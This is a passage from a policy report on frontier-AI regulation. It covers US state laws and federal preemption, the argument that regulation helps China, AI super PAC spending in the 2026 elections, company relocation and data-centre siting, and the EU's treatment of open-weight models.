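Companies complain most often about the cost of complying with many different laws. So far that cost looks modest for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and revenue figure, so a developer can comply in all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, which would mean reporting incidents within 72 hours everywhere and hiring one auditor. Lawyers disagree on what to call the result. In the week of the Illinois signing, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*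 (Crowell & Moring, 2026) described the three laws as "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) referred to an "emerging patchwork". The cost would become serious if states began to impose incompatible requirements, such as different tests before release.

National security is a better argument for federal testing than for federal control of all AI regulation. Federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and can judge whether a model would help someone build one, which a state agency cannot easily do. But checking whether a company has published its safety framework requires no security clearance, and state attorneys general are used to enforcing disclosure rules.

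The argument from interstate commerce is that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so a strict rule in California affects customers in Ohio, who have no vote there. Supporters of the Illinois law unintentionally strengthened this argument when they estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's people but about 40 percent of its AI market. They considered it an advantage that so few states could set a standard for all. Courts are unlikely to solve this problem for the companies, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states. Companies that want one rule for interstate AI therefore need Congress to set it.

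Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has been slow to provide anything better. Had the moratorium passed in 2025, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act could have taken effect as planned, and no federal law would have taken their place. A preemption bill with strong federal duties avoids this objection, unless it displaces the state laws immediately and leaves an agency to write the replacement. Developers could then spend years with no binding rule on catastrophic risk.

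State laws also produce evidence about what works. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states laboratories and finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Some of these experiments have already affected federal bills. Most of the duties in the House draft of June 2026 came from the state laws, and the draft proposed independent audits shortly after Illinois legislators had approved them. Reverse federalism would weaken this benefit, because states learn little from comparing laws they copied from one another, and Illinois was useful as an experiment where it departed from the template.

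### The argument from China

The claim that American oversight would help China appears at almost every stage of this campaign. In his 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane asked him to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with inconsistent rules, and predicted that Chinese companies would be unlikely to obey state laws. Enforcing a state law against a company in China would be difficult, but a Chinese developer that sold a frontier model in California would owe the same legal duties as an American one.

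Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the broader view that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this view depends on three premises: that a lead gained by deregulation will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that faster innovation makes the country safer overall.

Abiri challenges the first premise by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Deregulation may therefore give the United States only a few months' advantage. This is a strong argument against promises of lasting dominance, but a small average gap can hide a large one in a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, where a few months could matter. The rapid spread of AI abilities also makes domestic regulation less effective, since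 a dangerous ability that one country restrains may soon appear in another's models. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants to protect would still help. For example, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker regardless of which country's model gave the advice.

Abiri's evidence on the second premise comes largely from environmental law, where research has generally found small effects on competitiveness. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. AI may not behave like car manufacturing, but the state frontier laws can be judged without that comparison. They require little that the leading developers were not already doing, so it is difficult to see how they could end the United States' lead. A ban on releasing certain models, or a long wait for government approval, could do much more harm.

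On the third premise, Abiri argues that a race without safeguards creates shared dangers, including cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and eventually systems that nobody can control. In his view, if each country drops its rules because it fears the other, both end up less safe. China also regulates AI, though the argument for deregulation tends to assume it doesn't. It dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules for generative AI, partly to support the industry, but kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms with the state.

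OpenAI itself has largely stopped arguing that oversight is too great a burden. In September 2026 Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and wrote that strong safeguards were "not a concession against innovation", because the United States could not lead with technology that people did not trust.

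## AI money in the 2026 US elections

OpenAI's Greg Brockman, hoping for federal preemption, helped to fund a super PAC in a network called Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $20 million to its nonprofit arm. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, including smaller groups, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost in November, but it was a very good year for Democrats.

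### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The group has one arm for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats.

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its election filings show much less, with $50.8 million for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by affiliates that do not file. If the network hopes to frighten opponents, it has an obvious reason to announce the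 larger number.

Meta set up its own super PACs, which Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* groups with the other pro-AI committees. The American Technology Excellence Project supports friendly candidates for state office across the country, and another PAC works in California. Meta planned to put tens of millions of dollars into them. Because they concentrate on state races, the congressional totals in this section leave out most of Meta's effort.

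Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and is tied to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. When Anthropic announced its gift in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation received vast sums, WYSU (2026) reported.

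*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. A gift that pays for public education can still free other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

Neither side is fully open about its funding. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, though Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI and Google (CNBC, on Rep. Lieu's website). Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

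Both networks accept some regulation. They disagree mainly about whether federal law should displace state laws, and on what terms. Both are also well funded. By late June, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and groups on Leading the Future's side $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Voters could rarely tell from the advertisements what the donors wanted. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The advertisement never mentioned AI explicitly, and came closest in praising his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Public First's committees ran similarly generic advertisements, according to News Times (2026).

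It made sense for the committees to campaign on the issues that would win votes in each district rather than on AI. In an NBC poll in March, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. However, a candidate who wins on other issues has no mandate from voters on AI policy, even if donors later claim otherwise.

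### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to stop him because of the bill. It also promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians in other states who treated AI the same way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

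The network spent about $8.1 million against him, and committees on the safety side spent $18–19 million supporting him. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the same figure. Much of the rest of the safety side's spending came from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also wants AI regulated.

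Bores made AI regulation a central part of his campaign. Think Big's advertisements instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backed Leading the Future. Bores's campaign called the advertisements false and defamatory and demanded that the super PAC withdraw them.

On 23 June Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports that outside groups spent more than $39 million on the race. That made it the second most expensive House primary on record, according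 to the tracking firm AdImpact, cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost to Lasher, but the group gained little of what it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to work on strategy, wrote that it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

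The $8 million probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favourite, and Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attack had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before it began. Calvin is an ally of Bores's cause, and the $18 million of advertising in Bores's favour explains his rise at least as well. The margin was a few thousand votes, so the attack could have mattered, whether it helped or hurt Bores.

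Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", saying his side had proved that it could raise money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that people only need to spin when they fail. Leading the Future did not mention Bores in its statement, but restated its support for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

### Why a win rate misleads

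Many reports on the November results combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries spent about $250 million, of which about $170 million came from cryptocurrency. Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks both industries' spending.

Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, said it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to races its side lost.

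A raw win rate counts a small payment to a safe incumbent the same as $64 million spent on one Senate seat. It also doesn't show whether the money changed the result. A committee that supported only incumbents in safe seats could reach nearly 100 percent without affecting any race.

White's *Election results* classes a general election as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, the ratings are the Cook Political Report's from late October, so an upset does not make a safe seat count as competitive. White scores primary money separately, by who won the primary. The AI and cryptocurrency committees together achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 percent), but 28 percent of their primary money went to the losing side.

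Even this method works poorly for a race like the one in Manhattan, because Tech Influence Watch generally counts a goal as achieved if a candidate the industry opposed loses. By that standard, Leading the Future succeeded against Bores, although the winner had co-sponsored the same bill.

### The AI money in November

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on the Bores race. They then largely avoided close contests in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to close contests. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

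The claim that most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to losers therefore applies mainly to cryptocurrency, especially the $64 million it spent in Ohio. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve competitive races that had a result by the following morning. AI groups had spent money in nine of them.

| Race | AI money | Spender | Result |
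|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), partly in her primary runoff | Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Hinson lost |
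| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | Buckhout lost |
| | $612,000 against Buckhout, in the general election | Guardrails Alliance | |
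| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Evans lost |
| | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Larsen's super PAC | |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. Stan gives a higher figure of $4.8 million for South Carolina.

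Seven of the eight Republicans whom AI groups supported in these races lost, as did both Republicans whom AI groups opposed. Party explains these results much better than AI policy does, since Public First, which wanted more regulation, and Leading the Future, which wanted less, both backed Republicans who lost. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted about four points more Democratic than public polling had suggested, which neither network could have planned for.

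Buckhout's case also shows why primaries should be counted separately. Candidates backed by Leading the Future, including Buckhout, won its first three primaries in March, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as all but guaranteed. Her race counts as a success in a tally of primaries, although the money did not put her in Congress.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that support for AI itself cost candidates their seats. It rated members of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That would be good evidence if boosters were much rarer among Republicans who kept their seats, but Newsweek did not report how many of those were boosters.

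There is better evidence that voters disliked data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertising about the issue, nearly twice what AI super PACs spent in the whole cycle. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But much of the groups' advertising was about electricity bills and tax breaks, so voters it persuaded may have had no opinion on safety frameworks for frontier models.

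Leading the Future lost the close race on which it spent the most. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though some Republicans it had backed also lost. Leading the Future had claimed success earlier in the year, when Fox News reported that it was expanding into more Republican primaries after a run of wins. Donald Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates it was about to support, so their chances were good without its help. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

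### What the money bought

Money is most likely to change a result in a primary for an open seat in a district that is safe for one party. Few people vote in these primaries, most of them know little about the candidates, and half a million dollars buys a lot of advertising. Leading the Future probably helped a few friendly Republicans this way. But a few of the House's 435 members cannot pass a preemption law, and the network could not be sure how they would vote on one.

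The committees have more to gain from influencing politicians they never attack. Speaking to NPR before the primary, White argued that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the spending was largely a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Kovacevich likewise thought that Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they regulated AI without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

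A lawmaker can roughly estimate how much sponsoring a bill would reduce their chance of re-election by multiplying the chance of being attacked for it by the damage an attack would do. If a legislator expects a 10 percent chance of an attack that would reduce their chance of re-election by 20 points, the expected loss is 2 points, which might be enough to make a nervous legislator drop the bill. Leading the Future can raise either estimate by winning a conspicuous fight. Public First can lower the estimated damage from an attack by promising money to anyone who is attacked, and Carson has promised that no official who backs safeguards "will stand alone".

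The cryptocurrency industry used this strategy in 2024 through its super PAC, Fairshake, which raised a very large fund, attacked a few critics and supported allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, Fairshake took credit within hours. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was a good way to end a career. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces much of Leading the Future's staff and tactics to Fairshake's campaign.

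Fairshake's claim about Brown was doubtful, because Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024 and any Democrat there would have struggled. The claim could still deter other senators if they believed it. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, that the industry had wanted and many Democrats supported. Fear of Fairshake may have helped it pass, but so may Trump's enthusiasm and the votes of members who agreed with it. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White expects lawmakers to be less afraid of Fairshake now.

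The AI networks had a harder task than Fairshake did in 2024, when few voters held strong views on cryptocurrency and nobody was spending comparable sums to defend its critics. AI, by contrast, was already unpopular, and much of the money came from people who wanted more regulation. Candidates attacked with AI investors' money could also cite the attacks as a reason to vote for them, as Bores tried to do.

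Deterrence is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The observable evidence mostly suggests that deterrence was weak. Lasher kept his position on AI. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future threatened Bores, and Illinois passed a stricter law almost unanimously the following spring.

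These cases are limited evidence. Parts of the industry supported the New York and Illinois laws by the time they passed, so legislators did not have to defy the industry to vote for them. Most of Leading the Future's money went to congressional races, and members of Congress may have been more cautious than state legislators. But Congress was already slow to regulate AI before any of these committees existed.

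A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico in June that the group was unlikely to mount another attack on the scale of the one against Bores. It ended the elections with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks of that size. Legislators can see this in its filings and now have less reason to expect an attack, unless the donors pay for a new fund before 2028.

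## Relocation in practice

No frontier developer has publicly moved its headquarters, researchers or training runs because of an AI law, though the prospect comes up often. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted an exodus from California, and according to Abiri, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Elon Musk announced the best-known recent departures from California in July 2024, when he said SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas and blamed a state law on schools and gender identity. Smaller moves could escape notice, because companies rarely explain why they chose a particular city for a new office.

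"Relocation" can mean moving four different things, and each move escapes different rules.

| What moves | What the company can escape | What still binds it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company law and some taxes | Rules on its offices, staff and sales | OpenAI, a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco |
| Staff and offices | Payroll taxes, employment law, any duties attached to local research | Rules on sales | Manus, from China to Singapore |
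| Training runs | Energy prices, building permits, local copyright law on training | Rules on sales | No known case caused by an AI law |
| Sales | Market-access rules | Rules of the place where it works | Meta's multimodal Llama models, withheld from EU developers |

### OpenAI's restructuring in California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. By 2025 it wanted to reorganise so that investors could hold shares in a new for-profit company, and $19 billion in funding depended on the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could sue or set conditions. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions wanted him to enforce the charity laws strictly. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a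 competitor, had urged him in December 2024 to stop the conversion.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the plan. The company replied that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Altman had used the same phrase in 2023 when he withdrew his threat to leave Europe. SFist (2025) noted that OpenAI was spending millions on new San Francisco offices at the time of the report.

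This dispute concerned charity law, not AI regulation. Bonta had to decide whether a charity was giving up assets it held for a public purpose, and he would have faced the same question whatever OpenAI's business was.

Leaving California would probably not have ended its attorney general's review. California's law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state. To escape that law, OpenAI would have had to move its charitable assets as well as its headquarters, and trying to do so mid-review would have invited the lawsuit it wanted to avoid. OpenAI's nonprofit was also already a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general was conducting her own review, which lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

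The two sides settled the matter in a memorandum of 27 October 2025, published by the California Attorney General (2025). Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state.

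These terms do not ban a move. If the directors concluded that their duties required one, the attorney general would have three weeks to examine the decision and, if he disagreed, take the dispute to a San Francisco court.

The state got firmer terms on safety. Under the memorandum, a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee already had this power, so California's main gain is that OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The state could not easily negotiate similar terms with Google or Meta, because no charity controls them.

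### Manus and the reach of a home state

Manus did relocate, though it is not a frontier developer. It makes AI agents, software that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. The agents run largely on models that other companies trained.

The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in spring 2025. Manus then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company, Butterfly Effect, reincorporated. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let Manus get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. AI safety rules played no visible part in it. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, describes such moves as common among Chinese start-ups, which also hope for looser controls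 on data and technology exports.

In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal in January, and the authorities reportedly restricted Manus executives from leaving the country, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as Chan, Leung and Chan reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

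The commission gave no reasons. Zhou infers that it disregarded the Singapore address and focused on the technology, engineers and data that still tied Manus to China. The review rules cover indirect as well as direct foreign investment, and a buyer can count as having control if it can materially influence a company's technology or personnel.

An order from Beijing is not directly enforceable in Singapore or California. But some of Manus's executives were apparently within reach of the Chinese authorities, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, so both companies had reasons to comply.

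Meta cut ties with Manus in June, and Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong, though it will not begin that process before 2027. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus also plans to hire in China again.

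Manus had moved its legal seat and most of its staff out of China and had turned to customers abroad. These moves helped it attract American money, but China could still control who owned the company. China based its claim on where the technology came from, whereas market-access rules depend on where a company's customers are. An American developer that tried to leave could face similar difficulties, since the US government reviews foreign purchases of sensitive technology companies and controls exports of advanced technology. The comparison is limited, because China was blocking a sale to a rival power's company, not enforcing safety duties.

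### Where the data centres go

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power, estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, takes tens of thousands of leading chips about three months. The price of electricity matters a great deal to the owner of such a site. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a price difference of $50 per megawatt-hour changes its annual bill by $438 million. The fines under SB 53 are far smaller, and a developer would not escape them by training in another state.

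The large American sites fit this calculation. OpenAI's first Stargate data centre is in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built a complex for Anthropic in rural Indiana. Louisiana exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax in 2024, and Meta announced a $10 billion site there a few months later. Speed also matters in choosing a site. In Memphis, xAI moved into an empty factory and ran gas turbines before it had air permits for them.

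The availability of power, land and tax breaks can explain these choices without AI regulation. Anthropic even chose New York as one of the first two states for the data centres it announced in November 2025, five months after the state's legislature passed the strict version of the RAISE Act.

US export controls on the most advanced chips limit developers' choice of sites abroad. OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi, for example, depended on Washington's permission. A developer looking for a country with fewer rules still needs one to which the US government will allow chip exports.

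OpenAI named regulation as one obstacle when it paused Stargate UK in April 2026. The plan was to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The UK had no law for frontier developers at the time. The regulation in question was its copyright rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

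Energy is a more convincing reason than copyright, because OpenAI had presented the project as a way to run its models on British hardware, and running a finished model raises fewer copyright problems than training one. The company was also limiting its spending before a planned stock market listing, and may have preferred to blame British policy. Its researchers stayed, and OpenAI still called London its largest international research hub, TechRound reported.

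Six months later, Microsoft ended its involvement in a £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex, after the date for grid power slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). A lighter AI law would not have brought that date forward. Microsoft was the only customer that the developer, Nscale, had publicly announced for the project.

Copyright law is still the rule most likely to affect where companies train models, because liability usually depends on where the copying takes place. In 2025 Getty Images dropped part of its British lawsuit against the image-model company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The EU tried to close this gap in the recitals to the AI Act, under which developers selling general-purpose models in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever they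 train.

### The theory of regulatory flight

Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules for frontier AI could backfire if they drove developers to places with looser regulation. They suggested making compliance a condition of market access, since few people would move abroad to use a different model.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's response to regulation into two decisions, the first being whether the market is still worth serving. OpenAI faced this decision in 2023, when it threatened to leave the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more.

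A company that stays must then decide whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or build a second version for other markets. In simplified form, it sells one version if

A − V > B − W − S.

A is the company's revenue outside the EU if it sells the EU-compliant version there, and B is its revenue there if it sells a separate version. V and W are the running costs of compliance in each case, and S is the fixed cost of having a second version, including any extra work to meet other countries' rules. Suppose a separate version would raise revenue from €8,000 million to €8,050 million and cut running costs from €20 million to €5 million, but cost €100 million to maintain. After these costs, the company would have €7,980 million with the compliant version and €7,945 million with the separate one, so it sells the compliant version everywhere.

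S is large if a rule affects a model's original training, because the company would have to train two models, and small if the company only has to switch off a feature or add a label. Strict training rules may therefore spread beyond Europe, while companies can more easily limit their compliance with rules about individual features to the EU.

Developers have less reason to stay in a smaller market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) warn in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that companies might leave the UK market if Britain demanded something they did not already do. The British economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer has less profit there to cover the same fixed cost of compliance. The paper recommends building on companies' existing commitments and the EU's requirements, which would keep the extra cost small.

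A developer could leave the British market without moving its researchers out of London. But if a British law applied to research done in the country, Google could move some of the regulated work from Google DeepMind's London headquarters to California and still sell to British customers.

Rules on computing providers have a similar weakness. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that if one country made its cloud companies check and report on their customers, providers and customers might move to countries that did not, because developers can use data centres remotely. Some governments might even advertise their lighter rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. The paper recommends international coordination, modelled on the body that sets standards against money laundering.

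Market-access rules have gaps as well. To prevent circumvention, the AI Act covers systems outside the EU if their output is intended for use there. But Yew and colleagues point out that a company could place a human decision-maker between the system and the European customer, then argue that the output came from a person. This would work better for a recruitment agency than for a developer selling access to its model.

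### Evidence from pollution rules

Economists have studied regulatory flight for decades in manufacturing, where they call it the pollution haven effect. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed this research and found that strict rules can have small but statistically significant short-run effects on trade, employment and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, closeness to customers and the quality of local workers mattered more.

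Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, estimated that the Clean Air Act's amendments led the American multinationals subject to them to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These firms did not favour developing countries, though one would expect them to if they were mainly seeking lax regulation.

Moves within a country can be larger. Under the same law, US counties with poor air quality faced stricter rules than cleaner ones. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have appeared in the cleaner counties instead, so the figure does not measure a national loss.

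A factory that moves to avoid a pollution rule can usually keep selling to its old customers, but a developer that moves to avoid a market-access rule must still comply with it to keep selling in that market. Relocation should therefore be a rarer response to the main AI laws than to pollution rules, although a software company can move its researchers more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace. Greenstone's result should mainly concern an American state that regulates research or training within its borders, since a developer could move the work to the next state and keep its customers, its currency and most of its staff.

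## Open-weight releases as a means of shaping policy

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, gives up most of its control over the model, unlike one that moves abroad, which a regulator can still press to change or withdraw its model. Publishing can also reduce the developer's duties in the EU, and it creates users who have a reason to oppose restrictions.

### What a release changes

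If the Commission ordered OpenAI to take ChatGPT off the EU market, OpenAI could comply by switching off access. If it gave Meta the same order about an open-weight model, Meta could delete its official copies and ask other websites to delete theirs, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model it released on 15 October 2026 can run on two Apple desktop computers. People who run it at home do not need Meta's servers, so Meta cannot monitor them or cut off their access.

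Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. The model card still recommends adding guardrails around the model (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*), but a malicious user can leave them out.

A regulator can allow a hosted model onto the market, watch how it is used and intervene later. With open weights, the most useful checks have to happen before the weights are published. These checks can delay a release, so open-weight developers have a particular reason to resist the rules that would work best on their models.

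An open-weight release also gives the developer allies against regulation. Seven companies that run models for paying customers offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face offered the weights for download. Any of them could lose business if a government restricted the model, as could the companies that build products on it. They have their own reasons to object, without prompting from Meta, and legislators may find a small software company more sympathetic than Meta, as the open-source groups that criticised SB 1047 showed.

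### The EU's open-source exemption

To qualify for the AI Act's exemption for models under a free and open-source licence, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission's (2025) July guidelines explain which duties the exemption waives.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
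| Technical documentation for the authorities on request | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

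Developers of exempt models must also still cooperate with the authorities, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

The guidelines justify the exemption on the grounds that open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and accompanying information already provides much of the transparency the waived duties are meant to secure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the copyright duties remain because the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer obtained it.

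The required summary may not reveal much either. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, examined the summary Meta published for an earlier, closed model. It gave the summary about 72 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness.

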